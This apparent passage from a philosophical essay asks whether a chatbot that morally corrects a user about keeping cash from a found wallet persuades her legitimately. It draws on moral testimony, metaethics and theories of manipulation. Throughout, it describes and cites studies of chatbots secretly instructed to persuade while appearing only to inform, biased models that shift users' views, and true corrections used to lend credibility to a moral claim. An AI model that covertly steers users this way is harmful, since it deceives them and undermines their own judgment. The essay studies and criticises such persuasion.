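If keeping the cash is wrong whatever anyone thinks, the chatbot has to be reliable, just as a source on the law does. A chatbot that answers "that would be wrong" to every question about money would happen to be right about the wallet, and would replace her mistaken view with a correct one. But it would have given the same answer if keeping the cash were fine, so its answer is no evidence either way. Hills (2013) points out in *Moral Testimony* that we don't need an expert who is right about every moral question, only someone with the experience and judgment to be right about this one.

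It is less clear that the chatbot has to reason about morality. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, argues that current language models don't, because they produce apparent moral judgments by predicting the next word and can't derive the principles they should follow. The inference is doubtful, since how a model produces its output doesn't settle what it can work out. Even if Lu is right, a chatbot could track moral facts without reasoning, as a thermometer tracks temperature. Lu's more relevant point here is that a chatbot's moral output reflects the values of the engineers who built it and the people who rated its answers during training. If that is right, the chatbot probably tracks moral facts only about as well as those people do, and the user is in effect trusting strangers.

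She may also need some reason to think the chatbot is reliable. If it is reliable but she has no idea whether it is, she ends up with a true belief and nobody has deceived her, but she would have believed an unreliable chatbot just as readily. When we ask a stranger for directions, we do have some reason to trust the answer, because we know that most people can find their way around their own town, and we soon find out if the directions are wrong.

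In Pierson and Gibert's podcast interview *Sarah McGrath*, the philosopher Sarah McGrath explains that we can find out which of two weather apps is better by going outside, but we can compare two supposed moral experts only by using our own moral judgment.

How much this matters depends on how good the user's judgment is. Suppose she compares two chatbots' answers with her own on 100 moral questions, each with two possible answers. One chatbot is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, and their errors are independent of hers. The table shows how often each would agree with her on average.

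| How often the user is right | Agreements with the 90% chatbot | Agreements with the 60% chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82 | 58 |
| 60% | 58 | 52 |
| 40% | 42 | 48 |

A good judge can easily pick out the better chatbot. A mediocre judge would need many more questions to tell the two apart, and a judge who is wrong more often than right would prefer the worse one. Pierson and Gibert raise with McGrath the worry that the people who can identify a moral expert are the ones who least need one. McGrath agrees that the problem is deep, but thinks it is a practical one that might shrink if moral theorists came to agree. Chatbots may make it worse, because a chatbot trained on people's approval may share its users' mistakes, and users who agree with it would then think it more reliable than it is.

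All this applies mainly to bare assertions. Landes and colleagues regard language models as indifferent to the truth, but argue that this doesn't matter when readers evaluate the reasons for themselves, because any change of mind then rests on their own moral judgment. Readers still depend on the chatbot for any facts it cites, though they can check them.

### If moral claims are never true

The philosopher J. L. Mackie defended error theory in *Ethics* (1977). He argued that objective values would have to tell us what to do regardless of what we want, which would make them unlike anything else in the universe. McGrath (2004), in *Moral knowledge by perception*, quotes his further complaint that knowing them would take "some special faculty of moral perception or intuition". (She replies that if we have moral knowledge, we get at least some of it by perception.)

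If Mackie was right that there are no objective moral values, the argument from the user's own standards fails. She is wrong to believe that the question has an objectively right moral answer, so the chatbot's claim can't be evidence of what that answer is. To the extent that the chatbot changed her mind through that belief, its influence depended on her error.

Persuasion that relies on a false belief isn't necessarily manipulation. A friend might get a superstitious gambler to go home by telling him that his luck has run out. If the friend also believes in luck, he is sincere but wrong, whereas if he doesn't, he is exploiting a belief he knows to be false. Developers would be exploiting their users in the same way if they accepted error theory, on which nothing is really right or wrong, and trained a chatbot to write "you were mistaken". But parents and priests who pass on moral views also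 depend on the belief that some things are really right or wrong, so error theory isn't grounds for a complaint specific to AI.

Some of the influence may not depend on the false belief. We can test how much does by supposing that she becomes a convinced error theorist overnight. If the reply had made her think about the owner without the rent money, and she doesn't want to do that to anyone, she will still hand in the wallet, because her reason combines a true belief with something she cares about. If she had changed her mind only because she thought she had got a moral fact wrong, she no longer has a reason to hand it in. Mackie himself didn't want people to give up morality. He thought that we have to make it, since we can't discover it, and that its purpose is largely to make up for our limited sympathy for people outside our own circle.

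Hopster (2019), in *The meta-ethical significance of experiments about folk moral objectivism*, argues that findings on folk moral objectivism bear indirectly on whether Mackie's error theory is tenable. The theory requires that people claim objectivity for their moral judgments, and many people don't seem to do so for many of theirs. If the user thinks of the wallet as a question about what her community expects, she may have no false belief in objective moral facts for the chatbot to rely on. Error theory would then be most troubling for users to whom moral correction feels most like factual correction.

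### If "I was mistaken" expresses an attitude

Quasi-realists want to keep the words "I was mistaken" without the moral facts that Mackie rejected. Simon Blackburn, who introduced the term "quasi-realism", starts by observing that we have attitudes towards attitudes. For instance, we admire people who feel for strangers and think less of people who don't. When the user says she was mistaken about the cash, she is rejecting her earlier attitude from a point of view she considers better, perhaps because it takes the owner into account. She can even say that keeping the cash would be wrong whatever anyone thought. On Blackburn's account, this too expresses an attitude, since she opposes letting people's approval settle the matter.

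In *Thinking How to Live* (2003), Allan Gibbard gets a similar result from plans. Yesterday the user planned to keep the cash if she ever found a wallet. Today she plans to hand it in, and her new plan also covers yesterday's situation, even though she thought otherwise then. Nobody could carry out both plans, so she disagrees with her earlier self. A change of taste doesn't involve this disagreement, because if she goes off coffee, she doesn't conclude that she should have been drinking tea all last year.

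This gives a fairly precise sense in which a moral change of mind can be a correction without any mind-independent fact, but it can't show that the influence was legitimate. A person worn down by a cult's sleepless nights may also reject her former plans and sincerely say that she was mistaken. Almost any successful change of attitude will look like an improvement to the person who undergoes it. A quasi-realist who wants to know whether the user has a complaint must therefore ask how the change came about.

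The American philosopher Charles Stevenson thought that moral language expresses and influences attitudes. In *Ethics and Language* (1944), he treated "this is wrong" as meaning roughly "I disapprove of this; do so as well". He called a method *rational* if it changes someone's attitude by changing her beliefs, as when the chatbot tells the user that the owner has put up notices asking for the wallet. A *persuasive* method relies on the emotional force of words, as when the chatbot calls her a thief. He had earlier described an especially unobtrusive kind of persuasion, the *persuasive definition*, which changes what a word applies to but keeps its emotional charge. "Real honesty means giving back what nobody saw you find" looks like information about a word, but it also uses the user's wish to be honest to motivate her to hand in the wallet.

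Stevenson thought both rational and persuasive methods could be used well or badly. A carefully chosen set of true facts can mislead, and a vivid description can make someone see what she has been avoiding. He considered the choice of method a further ethical question, so the answer would again express an attitude. Alasdair MacIntyre objected in *After Virtue* (1981) that this view leaves no real difference between manipulating people and treating them as rational. That seems too strong. Stevenson could distinguish a true statement about the owner from an insult, and he could disapprove of manipulation as firmly as a realist does, though he couldn't prove, independently of all attitudes, that the manipulator is wrong. A quasi-realist would add that manipulation *is* wrong, and would be even if we all approved of it.

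Bare assertions remain difficult, because the chatbot neither tells the user anything new about the wallet nor necessarily stirs her feelings. Gibbard's *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) distinguishes Socratic influence, where someone's questions lead us to a conclusion we can see for ourselves, from giving weight to another person's judgment simply because they hold it. Gibbard argues that we can't coherently refuse all influence of the second kind, because each of us trusts moral judgments that other people helped to form, and so already treats their judgment as worth something. This argument may or may not extend to chatbots, but it suggests that taking a moral view on someone's word can make sense even if there are no moral facts.

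### Taking a moral view on someone's word

McGrath describes a man who knows about factory farming and sees nothing wrong with eating meat, but becomes a vegetarian because his wife tells him that it is wrong. This seems odd, though it wouldn't seem odd if he turned left because his wife has a better sense of direction. McGrath calls moral deference *pure* when the other person has no more information than the person deferring, whose own judgment isn't impaired. Deferring to someone who knows more of the facts, or because one is tired or biased, is *impure* and seems unremarkable. She cites Montaigne's suggestion that people in a quarrel should ask a passing stranger, since their own stake in it makes it hard for them to judge clearly.

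The user with the wallet may be more like someone in a quarrel than like the vegetarian. She stands to gain the cash, so she has a reason to distrust her own verdict. If she defers to the chatbot because it has nothing to gain, she is treating it as an impartial bystander, which can be sensible even if it isn't a moral expert.

McGrath's *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) asks why pure moral deference should seem odd if there are moral facts. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* reconstructs the puzzle as an argument against realism. If realism is true, some people are moral experts, and deferring to them shouldn't seem suspicious. It does seem suspicious, so realism is false. The argument also threatens any other view on which the answer to a moral question doesn't depend on whom you ask, including some that reject realism.

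McGrath doesn't accept the conclusion. She thinks there are objective answers and that we can in principle gain moral knowledge by deferring, although it is hard to know to whom. She also doubts that the truth of anti-realism would explain our unease. A theory of physics that people have never heard of wouldn't make them find it odd to defer to a physicist, and the same should go for morality. The explanation would instead lie in how people *perceive* morality, and she thinks most people perceive it as a matter of fact. The evidence on folk moral objectivism is less clear. But if she is right, the users most likely to feel corrected should have the least reason to be uneasy about deferring.

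The paper on epistemic peers offers another explanation, that we regard the supposed moral expert as our equal. McGrath illustrates how strange it is to defer to an equal on a plain matter of fact. If two people are looking out of the same window, it would be bizarre for one to take the other's word for the weather.

Hills thinks that reliability isn't the whole problem. In *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement* (2015), she accepts that we can get moral knowledge from testimony, but argues that if we are able to make up our own minds properly, we should. We should aim for *moral understanding*, which she defines by a set of abilities. A user who understands why keeping the cash is wrong can, to some extent:

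- follow an explanation of why it is wrong, and give one in her own words;
- work out the verdict if someone gives her the reason, and the reason if someone gives her the verdict;
- do the same for similar cases, such as a cash machine that pays out too much.

In Hills's example, a seriously ill friend asks you to help her die, and you ask a priest whom you rightly admire for advice. If he tells you only that helping her is acceptable, you may know what is right and do it. But you are acting on his word rather than on the reasons he responded to. Hills concludes that your action isn't fully *morally worthy*, because that requires doing the right thing for the reasons that make it right.

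*Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) replies that this may make relying on testimony less than ideal without making it bad. Hills's position is similar. She allows that children need moral testimony, and that some adults do better to trust it because they lack the relevant experience or weigh values poorly. She also discusses Karen Jones's example of Peter, who is sincerely opposed to sexism but bad at recognizing it. Jones thinks Peter should have believed the women who told him that certain men were sexist, even when he couldn't see why.

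*Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can also lead to understanding when it is cooperative and not mainly deferential. A user who asks the chatbot why, objects, and then applies its answer to the cash machine case seems well placed to gain that understanding. But she could feel just as corrected if she had accepted the verdict without discussion. Asking her about the cash machine case a week later would reveal more about what she had understood than asking her how she felt.

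### Deferring to avoid the risk of doing wrong

Enoch goes further and argues that deferring to a moral expert is sometimes a duty, because we ought to minimize the risk of acting wrongly, at least when other things are equal (*A defense of moral deference*, 2014, as summarized in his abstract for *Moral Deference*).

Suppose you are 60% confident that it would be wrong to help the friend who wants help to die. The priest thinks that refusing would be wrong, and you know that he is right about such questions 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, your confidence should fall to about 27%. If exactly one of the two options is wrong, there is now a 73% chance that refusing is wrong and a 27% chance that helping is. Insisting on your own judgment would expose your friend to the larger risk for the sake of your independence.

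The wallet case is different because handing the wallet in is almost certainly permissible, even if keeping the cash is too. A user who thinks there is a modest chance that keeping the cash is wrong can avoid the risk by handing the wallet in, without deferring to anyone or changing her mind. So Enoch's argument can give her a reason to do what the chatbot recommends without giving her much reason to believe what it says. The argument has more force where both options are risky, but then she needs to know how reliable the chatbot is, which is the difficulty McGrath identified.

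Enoch also explains why deference seems fishy even when it is justified. Moral emotions are about what makes an act right or wrong, such as the hardship of someone who has lost a wallet, rather than about rightness in the abstract. Someone who hands in the wallet because it is "apparently the right thing to do" lacks the more important concern. McGrath once found a similar explanation exciting but later gave it up. She thinks people usually form the moral belief before they start to care, so a person who learns from someone else that she owes a colleague more respect can still come to feel it.

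### Why people resist moral correction from a stranger

Philosophers who write about moral deference usually assume that everyone finds it odd. Andow (2019), in *Why don't we trust moral testimony?*, tested this on 301 people online. Each answered questions about whether a painting is large, whether a painting is beautiful, or whether an action is immoral. They rated how legitimate it is to rely solely on what a friend says about this, and whether someone who does so *knows* the answer. They also rated relying on firsthand experience. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from −100 to 100.

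| Topic | Legitimate to rely on a friend | Know from a friend | Legitimate to rely on experience | Know from experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of a painting | −1 | 47 | 47 | 46 |
| Morality of an action | −32 | −22 | 31 | 37 |
| Beauty of a painting | −48 | −38 | 56 | 53 |

Participants tended to think that you can't know an action is immoral just because a friend says so, though you can learn a painting's size that way. The ratings of knowledge are the stronger evidence of a special problem with moral testimony. For legitimacy, participants rated moral beliefs lower than beliefs about size even when they came from firsthand experience, and the additional drop for relying on a friend wasn't statistically reliable. (It is also not obvious what it would be to learn firsthand that an unspecified action is immoral.)

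Andow then found that perceived disagreement accounted for about 36% of the difference in legitimacy between moral testimony and testimony about size, and perceived deception for about 35%, though the two may overlap. Disbelief in moral facts didn't appear to account for any of the difference. None of the three explained the difference in knowledge.

Participants were more inclined to see a fact of the matter in the moral dispute, about hitting people just because you feel like it, than in the dispute about whether the Empire State Building is large. That probably reflects the choice of examples. Participants who saw more of a fact of the matter were slightly more willing to call relying on a friend legitimate. This fits McGrath's reasoning, but the link is weak and correlational.

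A person may accept a stranger's correction about the law but refuse the same stranger's moral correction, even though she thinks both kinds of question have right answers. She can look up the law, and she will rarely suspect a stranger of lying about it. On moral questions, she expects people to disagree and suspects that some pretend to be better judges than they are. She may also consider herself as competent as the stranger, who has the same evidence she does. And if she is the kind of person Hills describes, she wants to hear the reason even from someone she trusts.

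People might be somewhat less suspicious of a chatbot in this way, since they may not think it is showing off its virtue. Andow asked only about friends, so his results don't show how people would judge relying on an AI.

But his findings create a problem for the argument from the user's own standards. If people generally think it is illegitimate to accept a moral claim solely on someone's word, a user who does so has probably gone against her own standards, even if she feels corrected. The argument works better when the chatbot gives her a reason and she changes her mind because she finds the reason convincing.

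### Whether the feeling justifies anything

We can test whether feeling corrected itself helps make persuasion legitimate by removing the feeling and keeping everything else the same. Suppose the chatbot is honest and reliable and gives the user a good reason. She sees that it is good, but feels only irritated because she had plans for the money. Her irritation doesn't seem to give her grounds for complaint. If the swindler persuades her instead and she does feel corrected, that feeling does not weaken her complaint.

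A user who feels corrected is arguably endorsing the chatbot's influence on her, and people are generally entitled to accept influences on themselves. But the chatbot's reply helped produce that endorsement, and a cult member also endorses what happened to her. The user's endorsement would count for more if she kept it after learning how the chatbot produced its reply and what the reply left out. She can feel corrected without knowing either. Philosophers who define manipulation as hidden influence have a similar concern.

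A better defense comes from philosophers who think that if something seems true to you, you have some reason to believe it until you find grounds for doubt. So if it now seems wrong to the user to keep the cash, she has some reason to think it is. But that doesn't show that the chatbot led her to this belief fairly. Her reason also comes from the act seeming wrong to her, and the feeling of having been corrected seems to add nothing to it.

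The feeling might still be useful evidence that she has responded to a good reason or a reliable source. How useful depends on how much more often sound replies produce it than unsound ones, which nobody has measured. Suppose sound replies make 80 in 100 users feel corrected, equally fluent unsound ones make 70 in 100 feel that way, and both kinds are equally common. A user who feels corrected should then raise her confidence that the reply was sound from 50% to only about 53%. The real gap may well be small, because a user who believes there is a right answer, doubts her own and trusts the source could feel corrected whether or not the source deserves her trust. She would learn more by trying to explain, without mentioning the chatbot, why somebody else should hand in a wallet.

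## How feeling corrected can hide moral persuasion

Feeling corrected may also make unfair influence harder to spot. When the user learns that the museum closes at five, not six, she doesn't wonder whose interests the closing time serves. If she takes "keeping the cash would be wrong" the same way, she may not question it either.

### What she might miss

She might not notice that the reply contains a value judgment. The chatbot treated the owner's loss as more important than the finder's luck, but someone who thinks careless people should bear the consequences of their carelessness might have ranked them the other way round. After reading "you were mistaken", she is likely to look for her mistake rather than question the ranking.

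She might also miss that somebody chose which way to push her. Suppose a company that insures people against losing their wallets runs the chatbot and has set it up to persuade finders to hand wallets in. The answer may be right, but the company would have given the same instruction if it were wrong. Someone trying to report the law accurately doesn't get to choose the answer in this way, because what they should write depends on what the law is.

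Finally, she might not notice that (a) made (b) seem more credible. Reply (a) takes away her reason for thinking that the finder may keep the cash, but it gives her almost no reason to accept (b), which doesn't depend on the law. She could sensibly conclude that keeping the cash is wrong because it is illegal, and have no opinion about (b). If she instead looks up the law, finds that the chatbot was right about it and accepts the whole message, she is treating her check of (a) as if it also confirmed (b).

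A little of this extra trust may be reasonable. Suppose she thinks the chatbot is equally likely to be careful (right about 95% of legal questions and 80% of moral ones) or careless (right about 60% and 55%). Before checking the law, she should expect it to be right about 67.5% of moral questions. Finding that (a) is correct raises the probability that the chatbot is careful from 50% to about 61%, so she should now expect it to be right about 70% of moral questions. The gain is less than three points, and it would be zero if accuracy about law were unrelated to accuracy about morals. No experiment seems to have measured how much trust people actually add.

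### Influence she isn't aware of

Whether any of this is manipulation depends on how we define manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), an especially influential view comes from Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), who define it as hidden influence, meaning influence that you aren't conscious of and couldn't easily become conscious of. This explains what is wrong with the insurance company's chatbot. The user would make allowances for a salesman's commission, but she can't do so for an instruction she has no way of discovering.

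A chatbot that sincerely states a moral view is a harder case. It is doubtful that a chatbot can be sincere in the way a person can, but its designers can be. Suppose they trained it to say that keeping lost cash is wrong, and to mention the owner's rent, because they believe that keeping the cash is wrong and that the rent matters. The user may still not notice the chatbot's effect on her, as many participants in the first trolley experiment evidently didn't. If unnoticed influence were enough for manipulation, these designers would be manipulating users by having the chatbot state what the designers themselves believe.

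Sincere moral arguments often change people's minds without their noticing, so an unnoticed change of mind doesn't prove manipulation. For example, a man hears his sister explain over several dinners why she no longer buys cheap clothes. A year later he shares her view and believes he always has.

Defenders of the hidden-influence view can agree. The man could easily become aware of his sister's influence by remembering the dinners. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum also require that a manipulator intend to hide the influence, and she never did. The sincere designers can also say they never meant to hide their influence, if they are open about how they trained the chatbot. It is less clear that a user could easily become aware of it. The man can ask his sister what she was doing, but a chatbot's account of its own training may not be accurate.

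The view also has trouble with obvious manipulation, such as the encyclopedia's examples of nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips. Some philosophers therefore think that the manipulator must hide an intention, not the influence itself. Belohrad, for instance, holds that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. This doesn't cover every case either, since a teenager nagging for a phone isn't hiding any intention. But it does fit a chatbot instructed to change a user's mind while appearing only to inform her. She knows that the reply is affecting her beliefs but is wrong about its purpose.

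### Influence meant to lead her astray

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) defines acting manipulatively as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. Our beliefs should be true, and those we attend to should be relevant. Our desires should match what we think we have most reason to do, and our emotions should suit the situation. The ideals are the influencer's own, just as someone lies by asserting what he *believes* is false, even if it turns out to be true.

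In one of Noggle's examples, someone vividly describes starving children in Rwanda so that you will feel sad enough to give their suffering the weight he thinks it deserves. He appeals to your feelings without manipulating you. By the same reasoning, the sincere designers don't manipulate the user if their chatbot gets her to picture the owner without the rent money, whether or not she notices the effect. The same words would be manipulative if the designers used them to make her feel much guiltier than they thought a lost wallet warrants.

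Noggle accepts the awkward consequence that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fears isn't acting manipulatively, because he thinks the fears are appropriate. We have to condemn him for his racism instead. Likewise, a company could use a chatbot to spread a terrible moral view to millions of people without manipulating any of them, as long as it believed the view. Users would have to object to the view itself, or to one company having so much influence.

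Noggle's account is most useful for the two halves of the wallet reply, because it also counts true statements as manipulative when someone uses them as red herrings. If the designers have the chatbot mention the law because the user brought it up, they are answering her. But they are manipulating her if they include it because they have found that users accept moral claims more readily after a correction they can check. Noggle also counts deliberately omitting relevant information as manipulative, as when a charity doesn't mention how much of each donation goes on salaries.

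The two accounts therefore disagree about some chatbots.

| What the designers do | Manipulation as hidden influence? | Manipulation on Noggle's account? |
|---|---|---|
| State their moral view and their reason, and are open about the training | No | No |
| Openly try to make her feel guiltier than they think she should | No | Yes |
| Conceal an instruction to push a view they believe | Yes | Only if they think she needs to know about the instruction |
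| Add a true but irrelevant correction to make the moral claim look checked, and conceal why | Yes | Yes |

Both accounts require someone with an intention, and perhaps nobody has one. Developers who reward a model for replies that users rate highly might end up with one that tends to open with a checkable fact, although no one planned it. Klenk's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, seems to fit this case better. He thinks manipulators are negligent because they influence people without caring whether their method reveals any reasons to them. Developers who measure whether users agree but never ask why could be manipulating them in this sense.

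### Why persuaders would rather inform

People who want to change minds have a motive to look as if they are only giving information. In early 2026, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to name a political or social issue that mattered to them. Participants then read about an opposing campaign that wanted to talk to people about that issue. Depending on the version, the campaign aimed to inform or to persuade, and used human campaigners or an AI chatbot. The table shows how much each feature changed the average ratings on seven-point scales.

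| Rating | Persuading instead of informing, US | Persuading instead of informing, UK | AI instead of human, US | AI instead of human, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How acceptable the outreach is | −0.50 | −0.57 | −0.58 | −0.55 |
| How much it threatens one's freedom | +0.87 | +0.79 | +0.19 | +0.27 |
| Negative view of the organization | +0.38 | +0.40 | +0.55 | +0.48 |
| Willingness to take part | −0.18 | −0.23 | +0.02 | −0.03 |

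All the differences in the first three rows were statistically reliable, but in the last row only the British drop for persuasion was. So a campaign that admits it wants to persuade may still find people to talk to, but they will think worse of it before they hear its arguments. The campaign can avoid this by describing its outreach as information.

Campaigns may gain less from presenting themselves as informational when they use chatbots instead of human staff. The published UK coefficients imply that doing so would reduce the damage to a campaign's reputation by about 0.25 points with a chatbot, compared with about 0.55 with human staff. Participants disliked AI outreach even when it was only meant to inform.

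Participants were reacting to short descriptions, and the campaign always opposed them on an issue they cared about, which probably made them unusually wary. Someone who asks a chatbot about a wallet has started the conversation herself, so she may be less wary. The experiment also shows only that persuaders have a motive to present themselves as informing people, not that they do so. But this would work particularly well for a moral claim, since "keeping the cash would be wrong" is already phrased as a statement of fact.

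### What disclosure can do

The obvious remedy is to tell people when they are talking to an AI. Since August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know this.

Knowing that an AI wrote a message doesn't seem to protect people much from being persuaded by it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message in favor of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some were told nothing about the author. On average, support rose by 9.74 points out of 100. It rose by about one point less with the AI label than with the human one, a difference well within chance (95% confidence interval from 2.89 points less to 0.80 more), and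 by practically the same amount with the AI label as with no label. Older participants responded less favorably to messages labeled as AI-written than to those labeled as human-written.

Earlier results were more mixed. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people rated arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from an AI. But these ratings don't measure how much people changed their views.

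A more informative disclosure does have an effect. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot about one of 60 policy issues. They gave the chatbot the prompt that had persuaded people most in an earlier British experiment. It made the chatbot look like a source of information, with instructions to rely on facts, studies and expert opinion instead of emotional appeals, and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. Only the disclosure varied between participants.

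| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 |
| A label saying that the content was AI-generated | 13.1 |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and its instructions | 6.3 |

The plain label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. Nearly everyone in all three groups said afterwards that they had been, and 29.5% of those who had seen no label remembered seeing one. Participants who read the fuller disclosure learned which position the chatbot would promote and that it had been instructed to hide its aim. They argued back more in their heads and found the conversation more manipulative.

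The fuller disclosure shows users that somebody chose which view to promote, but it doesn't identify the value judgments or stop a true correction from making the next sentence seem more credible. A chatbot could help with both problems by writing "you can look up the first point, but the second is a moral judgment that people dispute." It is unclear whether users would then treat the two claims differently.

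It also isn't clear that halving the effect was good. Some of the chatbot's evidence was presumably sound, and participants who discounted all of it because of the chatbot's purpose may have ended up with worse-informed views. The experiment measured how far people's views moved but not whether they were right to change them. The instruction to hide the aim may have put people off more than the aim itself, but the results can't separate the two because everyone in the last group read about both. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also point out that the honesty of such a disclosure depends on the organization that writes it.

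For everyday moral questions, there may be no such instruction to disclose. An ordinary chatbot probably has no instructions about lost wallets, and its answers come from its training. Disclosing that "we trained this model on answers that people approved of" could be as uninformative as the plain label.

### Noticing the bias for oneself

Users sometimes suspect bias even when no one has disclosed it. For *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues recruited 299 American Democrats and Republicans to talk to versions of GPT-3.5 secretly instructed to be liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants asked the chatbot about obscure political topics. In another, they played a mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services, and discussed their plan with the chatbot.

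The chatbots swayed people even against their own party. After talking to the conservative version, Democrats allocated an average of 5.7 percentage points less to education and 5.5 more to veterans. After talking to the liberal version, Republicans allocated 6.6 points less to public safety and 5.0 more to education.

Of the participants with a biased chatbot, 54% said afterwards that it was biased. Fisher and colleagues found no reliable difference between the answers of people who noticed the bias and people who didn't, and conclude that it influenced both groups similarly. This is limited evidence, because only about 100 people noticed, spread over two parties and two kinds of bias, and the researchers accept that they may have missed a difference. Participants were also asked about bias only after the conversations, so some may not have suspected it until then. And if the people who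 noticed were those who had seen the strongest bias, noticing could have reduced its influence on them without the comparison showing it.

So the study doesn't contradict the experiment in which disclosure halved persuasion. Participants in that experiment read the chatbot's actual instructions before the conversation, which is very different from becoming suspicious during it. The warnings about partisan bias that weakened persuasion in DiGiuseppe and Robison's study also came before the conversation.

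How the bias worked is more relevant to the wallet case. In the budget task, the biased and neutral versions used much the same persuasive techniques but differed in emphasis. The conservative version emphasized citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal one emphasized equity and the most vulnerable. A user could check every sentence, find nothing false and still not see that somebody had selected the considerations. She might not think to look, since participants had come for information. About 81% of their opening questions about the obscure topics simply asked what the topic was.

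### Learning how the reply came about

If the user can't rely on her feeling, a label or her own suspicions, she might ask whether she would still accept the change in her view after learning how it was produced. Suppose she finds out about the insurance company. If she still thinks keeping the cash would be wrong because the owner needs it for rent, her view rests on a reason that doesn't depend on the company's honesty. If the view now seems baseless, it probably rested on her trust in a source she wrongly thought was neutral.

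In the experiment on disclosing instructions, about half of the average shift remained when participants knew the chatbot's aim. This is a rough guide to how people might respond to learning the aim afterward, because these participants knew it from the start, and someone who has already changed her mind may be slower to change it back. The average could also combine two groups, one that ignored the disclosure and one that ignored the chatbot.

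The test can reject good arguments. The owner needs the rent money regardless of who profits when the user remembers that, and if she drops the view because she is annoyed with the company, she is using the company's motives to answer a question about the owner. The test can also approve bad influence, because a sufficiently thorough persuader changes the standards she will later use to judge the persuasion. It is also unclear how much the test requires her to learn. Nobody could take in everything that went into training a model, but a one-line summary may leave out the part that would have changed her mind.

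### Pushing the other way

The user, or more realistically a researcher, can also ask whether the same method could have moved the user in the opposite direction. If she had planned to hand the wallet in, the chatbot might have told her that people who carry that much cash can usually spare it, and that she has rent to pay too. In the study by Teng and colleagues, ratings moved whichever way the chatbot pushed.

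If a method persuades people of right and wrong answers equally well, a user's being persuaded by it is no evidence that her new view is right. Suppose operators push right and wrong answers equally often. If the method persuades 30 in 100 users either way, half of the people it persuades end up with the wrong answer. If it persuades 30 in 100 when it pushes the right answer and only 10 in 100 when it pushes the wrong one, three quarters of the people it persuades end up with the right answer.

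The test is hard to apply because it is unclear what counts as the same method. Giving reasons can move people in either direction, but it would be absurd to distrust all reasons because of that. A specific reason, such as the owner needing this money for rent, can hardly be used to argue for keeping it. Almost any persuasion can therefore be made to pass or fail the test by describing its method more narrowly or more broadly. Noggle would add that the same technique can be honest advice when used in one direction and manipulation when used in the other.

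A researcher could hold the description constant by using the same model and instructions and reversing only the conclusion. To know which conclusion was right, she would have to start with questions on which nearly everyone agrees, such as whether it is wrong to cheat on a lifeguard exam. But people would resist an argument for cheating simply because their views are firm, so their resistance wouldn't show that they can tell good arguments from bad ones.

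### Taking away the law

The remaining test is whether the moral claim (b) still persuades people without the factual claim (a). A researcher could show some people only (b) and others (a) followed by (b), then ask everyone whether keeping the cash would be wrong *even if the law allowed it*. Seeing (a) should make little difference to the answers, because the question rules out the law as a reason.

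It would help to have a third group, who read (b) after a correct but irrelevant correction, for instance that the lost property office closes at five and not at six. Suppose the results were these (the figures are invented):

| What people read | Agree that it would be wrong even if legal |
|---|---|
| Only the moral claim | 40% |
| The correction about the law, then the moral claim | 55% |
| The correction about closing time, then the moral claim | 54% |

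A closing time has no bearing on whether keeping the cash is wrong, so the extra 14 points would have to come from the chatbot being right about something. That is far more than the roughly three points that seemed reasonable in the earlier example. If the correction about closing time had raised agreement only to 41%, the extra points would come from the content of the law instead. Perhaps people take the law as a sign of what finders owe to owners, which is not foolish.

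This test is the most direct check on borrowed credibility, but it works only for facts that the moral claim doesn't depend on. If the researcher removed the fact that the owner needs the cash for rent, the moral claim *should* lose some of its force, so the test would make an honest argument look like a trick. A moral claim that persuades without any facts isn't necessarily honest, since "Only a thief would keep it" might persuade people very well by itself.

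The user could try a rough version of this by covering the sentence about the law and asking whether she still agrees with the rest. But she already knows the chatbot was right about the law, so it would be better to show the rest to a friend who hasn't seen that sentence.
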